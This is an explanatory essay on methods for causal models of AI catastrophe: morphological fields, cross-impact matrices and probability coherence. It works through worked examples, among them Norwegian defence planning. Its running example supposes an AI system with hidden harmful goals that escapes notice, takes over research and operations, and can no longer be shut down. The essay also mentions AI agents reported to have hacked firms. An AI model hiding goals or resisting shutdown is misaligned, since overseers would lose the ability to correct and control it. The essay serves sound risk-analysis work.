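# Causal models of AI catastrophe built with morphological analysis, cross-impact matrices and Bayesian networks

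## What a causal threat model adds to a catastrophe story

A causal model of AI catastrophe is a table or diagram that shows which conditions would have to hold for artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a disaster for human civilisation as a whole, how each condition affects the others, and how likely the disaster is. Most accounts of such disasters are stories. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells a well-known one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips eventually kills the humans who might switch it off.

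Three older methods can turn a story into a linked model. Morphological analysis lists the combinations of conditions that can exist together. A cross-impact matrix records how each event, if it occurs, changes the chance of every other event. A Bayesian network joins many causal links into one probability model. Analysts have tried these methods in defence, intelligence and energy planning, so we have some record to judge them by.

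### A made-up story and its gaps

In a made-up but fairly typical catastrophe story, several companies are racing to build the most capable AI system, and each believes that whoever comes second will lose its investors. Safety reviews that once took months now take two weeks. The understaffed regulator accepts the companies' own reports. One company deploys a system that acquired harmful goals in training, and nobody notices because the system does its work well. There may or may not be a warning, such as the system breaking into another firm's computers and its owners having to explain themselves in public. The system takes over more and more of the company's research, then of its customers' operations, and by the time people want to shut it down, they cannot.

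The story is easy to follow but leaves some basic questions unanswered. Would people have lost control without the race? The regulator's staff shortage may have been unrelated to competition, in which case the race coincided with the weak oversight but did not cause it. Was weak oversight necessary, or would a thorough review have missed the harmful goals too? The role of the warning incident is also unclear, since the ending is the same without it.

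These gaps matter most to someone who wants to prevent the catastrophe. The story leaves open whether the race is what weakens oversight. If it is, more money for the regulator may achieve little while the race lasts, because the companies will press for exemptions. If the two are unrelated, the money might be enough by itself.

A story runs forwards in time, so readers easily assume that earlier events caused later ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adopts advice from the developers of STPA, a method for finding hazards in engineered systems, to start from the hazard and work back to its causes. One reason is that a cause and a hazard sometimes occur at the same moment, which an analyst who expects one to follow the other may miss. In the example, the harmful goals and the weak oversight are both present on the day of release.

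The story also has no timeline. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive path to catastrophe, an abrupt large-scale event, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The story could fit either path, since people might lose control over a weekend or give it up through many small decisions over a decade. The slower path offers far more chances to intervene. Any probability also needs a time period, because a 10% chance of disaster within a year calls for a very different response from a 10% chance within a century.

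### What a threat model is

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Such a model explains how the harm comes about, from first cause to outcome. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modelling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist, and calls the wider activity "risk modelling". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, also uses "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Bales's broader sense suits the example, which has no attacker.

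In Bales's own threat model, AI contributes to harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, which interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The same idea applies to probabilities. In the example, weak oversight may be fairly harmless when the system's goals are benign, and harmful goals may be manageable under strong oversight, so the danger may come almost entirely from the combination of weak oversight and harmful goals. Building a causal model requires deciding whether the two conditions interact in this way, which a story can leave open.

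Many threat models are also conditional. Bales assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agents will have insatiable, unbounded goals. The last assumption rules out the paperclip system. Making such assumptions is legitimate, but it affects how the resulting probability should be interpreted. If A stands for the assumptions and C for the catastrophe, the model yields the probability of C given A, and its contribution to the overall risk is that figure multiplied by the probability of A. A 30% chance of catastrophe under assumptions that are 10% likely adds three percentage points to the overall risk. Results from threat models that rest on different assumptions cannot simply be added or compared.

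Researchers disagree about whether a threat model needs numbers. Bales sets out only to show that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to call for further exploration, and compares this with how NASA examines possible failures of a space mission without arguing that any of them will happen. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling needs both scenario building, which maps the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. In their view, scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs, and estimates give a comprehensive picture of the risk only when combined with scenarios. Both positions seem right for different decisions. Plausibility is enough to justify studying a danger, but choosing between funding a better regulator and funding better detection of harmful goals requires at least a view on which would lower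 the risk more.

Building a causal model has some benefit even before anyone adds numbers to it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that building a model clarifies assumptions, exposes gaps in the evidence and shows where a path to harm has a bottleneck.

### Five variables

The first step is to replace the story's events with variables. A variable is a factor that can take different values, called its states. The example needs five variables with two states each and a set period, here the ten years from 2027 through 2036.

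| Letter | Variable | State the letter stands for | Other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Race | Leading developers run close together and time their releases to beat one another | No such contest |
| O | Oversight | Weak: at release, nobody independent of the developer has both the information and the authority to stop the system | Strong: somebody has both |
| M | Goals | Harmful: the system has goals its developer did not intend, and pursuing them would do serious damage | No such goals |
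| W | Warning incident | After release the system does limited damage in public, while people can still stop it | No such incident |
| C | Control | Lost: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the system, and do not regain that ability by the end of 2036 | Kept |

The wording of C follows the European Commission's description of loss of control but adds the condition about regaining it, because briefly losing control of one program is not a catastrophe. The table does not define a race as developers cutting safety reviews to win, because weak oversight would then be part of the race, and the claim that races weaken oversight would be true by definition.

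That claim has some practical support. Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer may consider advancing its own models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the EU's AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories of the EU code in July 2026 and insisted that they were for exceptional circumstances only. The clauses are evidence of a route from R to O, but they provide little evidence of how strong the effect is.

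Warning incidents have real counterparts as well. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open investigations as early as December 2026 over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Everyone estimating the five variables already knows about those incidents, which happened before the ten-year period, so W refers to a new incident.

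In the methods that follow, a scenario is a choice of one state for each variable. (Risk analysts often use the word for the causal path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, defines a risk scenario as a logical sequence of causal steps from hazard to harm.) Five variables with two states each give 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. The story covers two of them, because it fixes every variable except W. Fourteen others also end in lost control, including one with no race, strong oversight and no harmful goals, where people lose control through an accident that isn't part of the story. So the probability of the story can be tiny while the probability of losing control is large.

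A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. The chance of lost control given harmful goals is

P(C | M) = P(C and M) / P(M).

The joint distribution is the list of 32 probabilities, one for each scenario, adding up to 1. It is enough to calculate any conditional probability in the model. For example, the chance of lost control given weak oversight and harmful goals is the total probability of the four scenarios in which O, M and C all hold, divided by the total probability of the eight in which O and M hold.

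Nobody can sensibly guess 32 such numbers one at a time, and the three methods are largely ways to avoid doing so. The usual shortcut is to treat the variables as unrelated. Jackson and colleagues point out that five variables form ten pairs and ten variables form forty-five, and that most current AI risk models assume independence across all of them. They consider this assumption rarely justified.

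### Correlation and cause

Even a perfect joint distribution leaves out something the story seemed to offer. Two variables are correlated when knowing the state of one changes the probability of the other. One causes the other when changing it from outside would change the other. The joint distribution contains every correlation in the model and no information on which way the causes run:

P(R and O) = P(R) × P(O | R) = P(O) × P(R | O).

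The two products are equal, although the first reads naturally as a race that weakens oversight and the second as weak oversight that encourages a race. Two variables may also be correlated because a third affects both. If a race weakens oversight and also leads to hurried training that produces harmful goals, O and M will tend to occur together even though neither affects the other.

The warning incident shows how badly this can mislead. By the rules of probability,

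P(C | W) = P(C | W and M) × P(M | W) + P(C | W and not M) × P(not M | W).

An incident affects this sum in two opposite ways. It is evidence of harmful goals, so P(M | W) is higher than P(M). It also frightens people into acting, so P(C | W and M) is probably lower than it would be if the same system had caused no incident. If the first effect is larger, lost control will be more common in histories with an incident than in histories without one, even though each incident reduced the risk. An official who saw only the correlation might conclude that incidents are dangerous and discourage companies from reporting them, which would remove the protection and leave the harmful goals unchanged.

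The official needs to know the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, as distinct from an observation of its value. To estimate that effect, an analyst has to commit to a direction for each causal link, based on experiments, timing or knowledge of how the institutions work. That commitment is the main thing a causal threat model adds to the story. Someone who thinks the race has no effect on oversight can point to the link between them and dispute it.

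### Why regulators are asking for such models

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made this a concern for developers, where previously it had mostly concerned researchers. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess. For each risk, the developer must write scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model how the harm might arise and estimate its probability and severity. The chapter doesn't specify a method. Its glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and an estimate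 may be as coarse as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. The AI Office is paying for some of the missing work. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a €9.08 million tender that included risk-modelling workshops, with one lot on loss of control. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI announced a three-year project to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

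### Three senses of "reliable"

Developers and regulators have no agreed method, so they will have to argue about whether a given model is reliable, a word that covers three separate properties.

Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. An expert who gives lost control a probability of 5% and the whole story, including the race and weak oversight, a probability of 8% is incoherent, because the story is only one of the ways to lose control. Software can detect this error and often correct it. Coherence is useful, but coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models, standing in for human experts, gave estimates of cybersecurity risks that were coherent and directionally plausible, but it remained unknown whether they were accurate.

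Repeatability means that a different team, or the same team a year later, would arrive at a similar model and result. Two teams given the example story might choose different variables, draw different links between the same variables, or agree on both but use different numbers. The EU code requires tests of AI models to be reproducible, but its measures on risk modelling and risk estimation contain no such requirement. Agreement between teams is weaker evidence if they have all read the same few papers.

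A model is accurate if it matches the world. The usual test for probabilities is calibration, meaning that about 20% of the events a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred and the models are meant to help prevent them. A decade without a disaster would hardly distinguish a forecaster who gave a 5% chance of one from a forecaster who gave 20%, since both expected no disaster.

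Good calibration would not show that a causal model is right, even where records exist. A forecaster who has learned from long experience how often control fails after a warning incident could have cause and effect reversed and still be perfectly calibrated until somebody acted on the forecasts.

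## Morphological analysis: which conditions can occur together

Morphological analysis identifies combinations of conditions that cannot happen, so analysts don't need to estimate their probabilities. A group of analysts lists the variables in a problem and the possible states of each, then works out which states can occur together. The method is the oldest of the three and doesn't use probabilities or arrows between variables.

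### From jet engines to bomb shelters

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky was using morphological analysis by the 1940s to study jet and rocket engines, astronomical objects and the law of space travel. He wanted to consider every possible solution to a problem, including those that would not occur to anyone unprompted. As groundwork for new engines, he paired each form of energy on a list with every form on the same list to see every possible conversion. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) shortens the list to five forms and extends the method to three stages: the form in which energy starts, the form in which it travels and the form in which it is stored. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. For example, a hydroelectric plant charging a battery combines kinetic, electrical and chemical energy, in that order, while a combustion engine spinning a flywheel combines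 chemical, thermal and kinetic energy. Time's *Science* (1949) describes a similar solution Zwicky found for a jet engine that works under water, which was to use a fuel that burns in water instead of air.

Zwicky's procedure required examining every combination, which is feasible for 125 combinations but not for 100,000. In the 1980s Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently published a shortcut that judges pairs of states instead of whole combinations. Tom Ritchey, then at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, named it cross-consistency assessment.

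Ritchey became involved when the Cold War ended. Sweden's defence planners had prepared almost entirely for an invasion from the east, and Ritchey (2011) recalls in *Wicked Problems* that they had now lost their only enemy. The agency started a research programme on planning for a less predictable world, and in 1995 Ritchey began writing software for Zwicky's method. More than a hundred projects followed, on subjects such as nuclear sabotage, chemical accidents and the future of Sweden's bomb shelters. Researchers have since used the method on AI. With the software, a workshop of seven or eight specialists can change a judgement and immediately see which combinations remain. A typical project takes two to six days of workshops.

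### Why judging pairs is enough work

The table of variables and states is called a morphological field. The number of combinations in it is the product of the numbers of states, so *n* variables with *v* states each give *vⁿ* combinations. The number of pairs of states is much smaller:

n(n − 1)/2 × v².

Six variables with four states each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Analysts judge whether each pair of states from different variables can coexist. There are 15 pairs of variables, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of states, so this takes 240 judgements. If two states cannot coexist, the analysts remove every combination that contains both. Each pair of states appears in 4⁴ = 256 combinations, so ruling out the first pair removes a sixteenth of the total.

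| Variables, with four states each | Combinations | Pairs of states to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 96 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 448 |

In very small fields the shortcut saves nothing. The five two-state variables of the AI example give 32 combinations and 40 pairs.

### A Norwegian field from start to finish

Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* works through a morphological field that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built for Norway's 2007 defence study to examine what security challenges the country might face from abroad. The analysts chose four variables by asking who might threaten Norway, what for, by what method and with what means. For each variable, they set the most and least extreme states first, then filled in the range between them. The states had to cover every possibility and overlap as little as possible.

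| Actor | Goal | Method | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Regime change | Military control of the entire territory | Large-scale military force |
| Network | Political concessions | Military control of parts of the territory | Limited military force |
| Business enterprise | Military exercises or intelligence gathering | Denying access to an area | Large-scale non-military force |
| Individual(s) | Economic gain | Symbolic use of force | Limited non-military force |
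| | | Peacetime operations | Economic sanctions |
| | | Attack on infrastructure or population | Other means |
| | | Economic force | |
| | | Criminality | |

The field has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations and 176 pairs of states. The analysts struck out about two thirds of the pairs. Most of these judgements are easy to accept, such as the judgement that an individual cannot mount a large-scale military operation. More surprisingly, the analysts ruled that no state could take military control of all of Norway. Russia was the only candidate they could identify, and they judged that Norway and NATO would have time to organise a defence while Russia assembled the forces it needed. Ruling out full military control also removed regime change from the results, because the analysts held that overthrowing the government would require control of the whole territory.

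Twelve combinations remained, less than 2% of the field. In the most serious one, a state uses large-scale military force to seize part of the territory and extract political concessions. The analysts then merged similar combinations into six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

### Impossible or merely implausible

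*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) illustrates several different reasons for striking out a pair of conditions. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, one possible policy was to give everybody the same quality of shelter and another was to build only in the largest cities. These policies contradict each other by the meaning of the words, so no new evidence could reconcile them. A study for a disaster-reduction centre in Kobe ruled out preventing earthquakes because it is empirically impossible. That judgement depends on what people know and can do at present, so it could change.

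Other pairs could occur but seem far-fetched. Ritchey uses a separate mark for these, which flags them but keeps them in the field. But the same paper counts "highly improbable" relationships as empirical incompatibilities, and Johansen uses nearly the same words. So in practice a group can strike out a pair because its members find it hard to believe.

Striking out pairs of conditions because they seem unlikely is risky, since small probabilities add up. Suppose a group strikes out ten pairs, each with an independent 3% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The group's table would then exclude futures with a combined probability of about a quarter, all of them futures that nobody expected.

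The Norwegian judgement about a full invasion seems to be an example of this, because it concerned whether Russia could succeed, and governments sometimes start wars they cannot win. Russia's advance on Kyiv in 2022 failed, but Ukraine's planners still needed to consider it beforehand. Johansen acknowledges that changing any pair would alter the outcome and recommends testing alternative judgements. If the analysts had allowed that one pair, they would have had a thirteenth combination, an invasion to overthrow the government, which is more serious than any of the twelve.

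In his 2011 book, Ritchey warns against excluding relationships that seem improbable today but might hold in five, ten or fifty years. He also describes a Swedish project on making producers responsible for their waste, in which the specialists built two fields. One covered the strategies open to the organisations running the scheme, and cross-consistency assessment cut it from 34,560 combinations to 480. The other covered the outside world and had 20,736 combinations. From these, the group picked eight that together included every state in the field and checked them for consistency, rather than relying on ruling out pairs.

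Ritchey reports that between 1% and 10% of combinations survive in most fields, but that fields about the distant future often keep far more, because analysts can exclude so little with confidence. A field about AI over the next ten years would probably be one of these. If only a dozen combinations survived, there would be reason to suspect that the analysts had excluded some they merely found unlikely.

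Ritchey also permits normative exclusions, which rule out combinations that are possible but undesirable. In a study of Swedish rescue services, fire chiefs ruled out giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it. Such exclusions make sense when a group is designing a policy, but they would be a mistake in a threat model because the analyst is looking for the undesirable combinations. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, allows only logical and empirical judgements at the start because people should establish what is possible before they discuss what they want.

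Since so much depends on judgement, another group might strike out different pairs. Ritchey reports trials in which several groups assessed identical fields, but gives no figures for how much they agreed. In *Morfologisk analys av SKI:s beredskap*, a study of Sweden's preparedness for nuclear emergencies, Stenström (2004) argues that the only way to assure the quality of such a model is to open it to criticism, which requires a written reason for every judgement.

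### Is the method exhaustive?

Zwicky called the approach "totality research" and presented it as an attempt to derive all solutions to any problem. *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (Kempf, 2015), a bachelor's thesis on software for the method, makes the stronger claim that the method makes it impossible to forget a solution.

If the states of each variable cover every possibility and do not overlap, any situation matches exactly one combination. Before the analysts strike out any pairs of states, the combinations therefore include every situation those variables can describe. But there is no procedure for showing that the analysts chose the right variables. Stenström recommends at most seven because people cannot keep more in mind at once, so the limit depends on the workshop participants and not on the problem.

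The Norwegian field has a gap of this kind. None of the twelve surviving combinations has a state using non-military force, so a government that sends civilian agents to cut undersea cables does not appear as a state actor. Johansen mentions, when discussing the terrorism class, that another state might support the attackers. The analysts had evidently thought of this, but their table could not record two actors working together. A catch-all value such as "other means" does not help much, because it makes the list formally complete without requiring anyone to think about what belongs there.

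Checking pairs can also miss conflicts among three states. In Kempf's example of a holiday, a trip of one to two weeks can cost less than €500, a short stay in an all-inclusive hotel can cost less than €500, and people do spend one to two weeks in all-inclusive hotels. Each pair is possible, but the three cannot occur together. Kempf's holiday field had 16,200 combinations, and 397 judgements on pairs reduced it to 4,641. Kempf then judged 678 selected triples and ruled out 144, which left 1,786 combinations. More than 60% of the combinations that had passed the pairwise check were therefore inconsistent by Kempf's standard.

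That standard was rather strict. One triple Kempf struck out was a bus trip of three to seven days costing more than €1,000, which is extravagant but possible. The field also includes cost, which depends on nearly everything else, and Kempf expects fewer such conflicts where the variables are more independent. Even so, the problem is serious for threat models, where the danger often comes from several conditions acting together. Rhyne dealt with it by reading every surviving combination, which works if few survive. Ritchey's software accepts judgements on more than two states at a time, but Ritchey suggests developing a model that needs many such judgements into a Bayesian network.

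Morphological analysis also doesn't assign probabilities to the surviving combinations. Seven of the twelve surviving combinations in the Norwegian analysis involve a state, but this doesn't mean that a state is the most likely attacker. The analysts divided military methods more finely than criminal ones, which produces more combinations. The surviving combinations also don't show the order in which conditions arise. A combination that includes a race and weak oversight would be the same whichever came first.

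Morphological analysis also leaves out causal direction. The analyst judges whether two states can coexist, and the judgement is the same whichever state is considered first. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, points out that this is why half a matrix is enough. In the model of Swedish rescue services shown in the Swedish Morphological Society's *MA/Carma* (2005), a user can select a level of planning, training and equipment to see which responses to a chemical accident are compatible with it, or select a response to see which resources are compatible with it. Both operations filter the same list, which corresponds to making an observation, although the software can make the results look like cause and effect. To learn what would happen if a rescue service bought better equipment, the user would need a model of interventions.

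### The two-axis grid

Scenario planners more often use a simple grid. They choose two important uncertainties, give each two extremes, and write a story for each of the four boxes. Ritchey notes that a two-dimensional classification like this is a very small morphological field.

Using only two axes hides the other variables. If the axes were the race and oversight from the AI example, each box would contain eight of the 32 scenarios, and the writer would describe only one. In the box with a race and weak oversight, most writers would probably describe a catastrophe and leave out the version in which the system's goals turn out to be harmless. Readers might then conclude that a race and weak oversight are enough to cause disaster.

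A practical advantage of the grid is that people can remember four stories. Johansen cites the scenario planner van der Heijden, who advises against using more than four because decision makers cannot work systematically with more. The Norwegian analysts also ended up with only six classes, but they made their cuts after going through the whole field and left a record that outsiders can check. Someone who draws a grid makes most of the cuts when choosing the axes, before looking at any combinations.

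Johansen concedes that nobody can be certain a field contains every possible scenario. The argument for the method is that it widens the range of cases considered. Wars are rare and seldom follow from observable trends, so defence planners need to look beyond the most likely developments. Assumptions about what causes what can narrow their view too early.

This claim is more modest than Zwicky's and more reasonable. It also suggests testing a field by whether it reveals anything its makers would otherwise have missed. The Norwegian field does not do especially well on this test. Most defence planners could have named the six classes without a table, and the most extreme case, a full invasion, is missing. But the table does give critics a way to argue about that omission, because they can find the one pair of conditions whose exclusion removed the invasion and read the analysts' reason for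 excluding it.

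## Cross-impact matrices: how one event changes the chance of another

A cross-impact matrix includes probabilities and direction, which a morphological field lacks. Each pair of events has two entries, one for each direction, so an analyst can claim that a race weakens oversight without also claiming that weak oversight encourages a race. Users of the method have never fully agreed on what an entry means, and much of the method's later history consists of attempts to settle the question.

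### From a card game to a computer program

The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they began by asking whether forecasts could be based on people's views of how future events might interact. They first applied the idea in a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and gave its probability, which Gordon and Helmer had mostly guessed. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects, for instance that event 12 was now 10 percent more likely and event 53 was 15 percent less likely. Players could also invest in an event to raise its chances, and the best investment might be in a minor event that would make the one they wanted more likely.

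Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who also tried out one version of the method, describes how the program worked. It played the game a thousand times and counted how often each event occurred. When an event happened, the program changed the probability P of every event it affected. Leaving out an adjustment for time lags, the rule amounted to

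P′ = P + s × P × (1 − P),

where s ran from −1 for a strongly hindering effect to 1 for a strongly promoting one. If an event failed to happen, nothing changed.

Gordon and Hayward chose this curve because it was convenient and seemed intuitively right. Selwyn Enzer, who also worked on the method, objected that it made large changes impossible for unlikely events. Under this rule, even the strongest influence can raise a 20% chance only to 36%. Enzer instead used odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. An influence that multiplies the odds by 20 brings them to 5, which is a probability of 83%. Enzer also assumed that an influence multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of how other events have already changed them.

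### One play of the matrix

Gordon illustrates the later version of the method with four unnamed events. Each entry gives the new probability of one event if another occurs. The figure in brackets is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change.

| If this event occurs | Its initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes | Event 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
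| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 (×1.50) | 0.85 (×1.89) | 0.40 (×0.67) |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 (×4.50) | – | 0.60 (×0.50) | 0.55 (×1.22) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 (×0.53) | 0.50 (×1.50) | – | 0.60 (×1.50) |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 (×1.00) | 0.70 (×3.50) | 0.55 (×0.41) | – |

(Some of these ratios differ slightly from the ones Gordon printed, which contain rounding errors. The original odds table also has a misprint, giving odds of 1.22 for a probability of 0.60 where the correct figure is 1.50.)

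The program picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event occurs. For example, if the program picks event 2, whose current probability is 0.40, and draws 0.31, event 2 occurs. The probabilities of events 1 and 3 then change to 0.60, and the probability of event 4 changes to 0.55.

Next the program picks event 4 and draws 0.72, so event 4 does not occur. This also has effects, which the program works out from the entries. Event 3 has a probability of 0.75 overall and 0.55 if event 4 occurs, so its probability without event 4 must be (0.75 − 0.50 × 0.55) / 0.50 = 0.95. The odds ratio between 0.95 and the overall 0.75 is 6.33, which raises event 3's current probability from 0.60 to 0.90. The program then draws 0.44 for event 3, so event 3 occurs and lowers event 1's probability to 0.44. The last draw is 0.58,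 so event 1 does not occur. This play has produced one scenario, in which only events 2 and 3 occur. The program repeats the process many times and reports how often each event occurred.

To test a policy, the analyst changes an initial probability, runs the matrix again and compares the results. Gordon does this with a second matrix, about the chemical industry. One entry in that matrix puts the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 5% if computers take over much of the work, down from 20% initially. But when Gordon makes the switch to computers certain and reruns the matrix, the chance of declining returns only falls to 13%. This is probably because the program settles events in random order, so in about half the plays it settles the question of returns before the switch to computers can affect it. All eight of the resulting probabilities in Gordon's two tests are within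 about a percentage point of halfway between the initial probability and the entry, so a planner relying on these runs would see roughly half the effect given in the matrix.

### Limits on the entries

The entries also depend on how the analyst asked for the initial probabilities. Gordon describes two ways to do this. Experts can judge each event as if none of the others had occurred, and the program then adds the interactions. Or they can take the other events into account from the start, in which case the program mainly checks whether their judgements are coherent.

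In the second case, the initial probabilities limit the possible entries. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 imagined futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60, so at least 10 futures must contain both. The chance of n given m is therefore at least 10/60, or 0.17. It is at most 50/60, or 0.83, because n happens in only 50 futures. An expert who believes that m makes n certain has to raise the probability of n to at least 0.60.

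The general rule follows from splitting event 1 into the cases with and without event 2:

P(1) = P(2) × P(1 | 2) + P(not 2) × P(1 | not 2).

The last factor, P(1 | not 2), is somewhere between 0 and 1. Putting in 0 gives the largest possible value of P(1 | 2), and putting in 1 gives the smallest:

(P(1) + P(2) − 1) / P(2) ≤ P(1 | 2) ≤ P(1) / P(2).

For rare events, the upper limit is the useful one. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and a race between developers a 50% chance cannot consistently give the catastrophe more than a 2% chance if there is a race. Many people would probably break this rule without noticing, and Gordon counts what experts learn from such inconsistencies among the main benefits of the exercise.

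All twelve entries in the four-event matrix respect these limits, but they are still incoherent. Each limit depends only on the initial probabilities, not on the entry for the opposite direction. By Bayes' rule, P(1) × P(2 | 1) must equal P(2) × P(1 | 2), because both give the chance that events 1 and 2 both occur. In this matrix, the first product is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 and the second is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The other five pairs of events also violate this equality.

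| Pair | Chance of both, starting from the first event | Chance of both, starting from the second event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.240 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.220 | 0.350 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.450 | 0.275 |

Running the program may not reveal the problem. With only events 1 and 2 in the matrix, it would return exactly their initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40, because it sets the effect of each event's non-occurrence to preserve them. The error would appear only in how often both events happen, which would be 0.125 in plays that begin with event 1 and 0.24 in plays that begin with event 2. The average is about 0.18, which neither matrix entry implies. Gordon suggests that a gap between initial and final probabilities can be a sign of inconsistent judgements, but judgements can also be inconsistent without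 producing a gap. In a threat model, the chance of several conditions occurring together is usually the figure that matters.

### What an entry means

Some of the entries cannot be conditional probabilities. If learning that one event occurred raises the probability of a second, then learning that the second occurred must raise the probability of the first. Event 1 raises the chance of event 3 from 0.75 to 0.85, but event 3 lowers the chance of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.15. Three of the six pairs break this rule.

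The chemistry matrix also has a pair like this, and there it makes sense. Declining returns on conventional research raise the chance of a switch to computers from 25% to 50%, while the switch cuts the chance of declining returns from 20% to 5%. Presumably companies turn to computers when returns on laboratory work fall, and the computers then raise returns again. Whoever filled in those two entries was thinking about causes, and the entries are compatible when read that way.

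Mitchell and Tydeman, whose work of 1978 Schindler reviews, found that many people answer the question as though it contained the word "first": if A happened first, what is the chance that B follows? On this reading the two products in Bayes' rule describe different sequences of events and have no reason to match. Let a be the chance that event 1 happens without event 2 having come before it, and b the chance that event 2 happens without event 1 having come before it. Then

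P(1) = a + 0.60b = 0.25,
P(2) = 0.50a + b = 0.40.

The solution is a = 0.014 and b = 0.393, and the chance of both events is 0.50a + 0.60b = 0.243. So the entries that contradicted each other as conditional probabilities are coherent as time-ordered ones. However, they imply that event 1 hardly ever comes first. The other five pairs also have valid solutions.

One event can come before another without causing it. For example, a warning incident may often precede a loss of control and still lower the risk of it. The time-ordered entry from warning incident to loss of control would then be high, while the causal entry would show a reduction.

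A third reading treats an entry as a correlation, which is how Schindler describes the factors in one version of the method. But an ordinary correlation is the same in both directions, so half the matrix becomes redundant and the method loses its main advantage over a morphological field. Enzer and a colleague, Alter, eventually concluded that the early versions had blurred the difference between correlation and cause, and that conditional probabilities did not apply directly to causal questions. A policy test needs causal entries because it treats making an event certain as an intervention.

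Even a causal entry can be ambiguous. Hilborn (1974), in *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices*, considers a case where A affects B and B affects C. Most people agree that the entry from A to C should be zero, because B carries the whole effect, but in practice they often include the indirect effect. In the AI example, a race weakens oversight, which makes lost control more likely. If an expert includes that effect in the entry from the race to lost control, the program will apply it twice, once directly and once when oversight weakens. Hilborn describes a researcher who had built several simulations of a ten-variable system and still produced two very different matrices of it on the same day. Hilborn proposed sketching the equations of a simulation first, even with unknown numbers, and copying only the direct links into the matrix.

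### Pairs do not determine the whole

The matrix does not determine how likely each scenario is, even if the experts settle on conditional probabilities and make every pair coherent. An example with three events is enough to prove this.

Let A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5, and let every pair be independent, so that each pair occurs together with probability 0.25. Every entry in the matrix is then 0.5, and no event appears to affect any other. Call the chance that all three happen t. The chance that A and B happen without C is 0.25 − t, and the same goes for the other two pairs. The chance that A happens alone is what remains of its 0.5:

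0.5 − 2(0.25 − t) − t = t.

Working through the other outcomes in the same way gives the whole joint distribution.

| Outcome | Number of such outcomes | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three events | 1 | t |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0.25 − t |
| Exactly one | 3 | t |
| None | 1 | 0.25 − t |

These probabilities add up to 1 for any t, and none is negative when t is between 0 and 0.25. The same matrix therefore fits any probability from 0 to 0.25 that all three events occur together.

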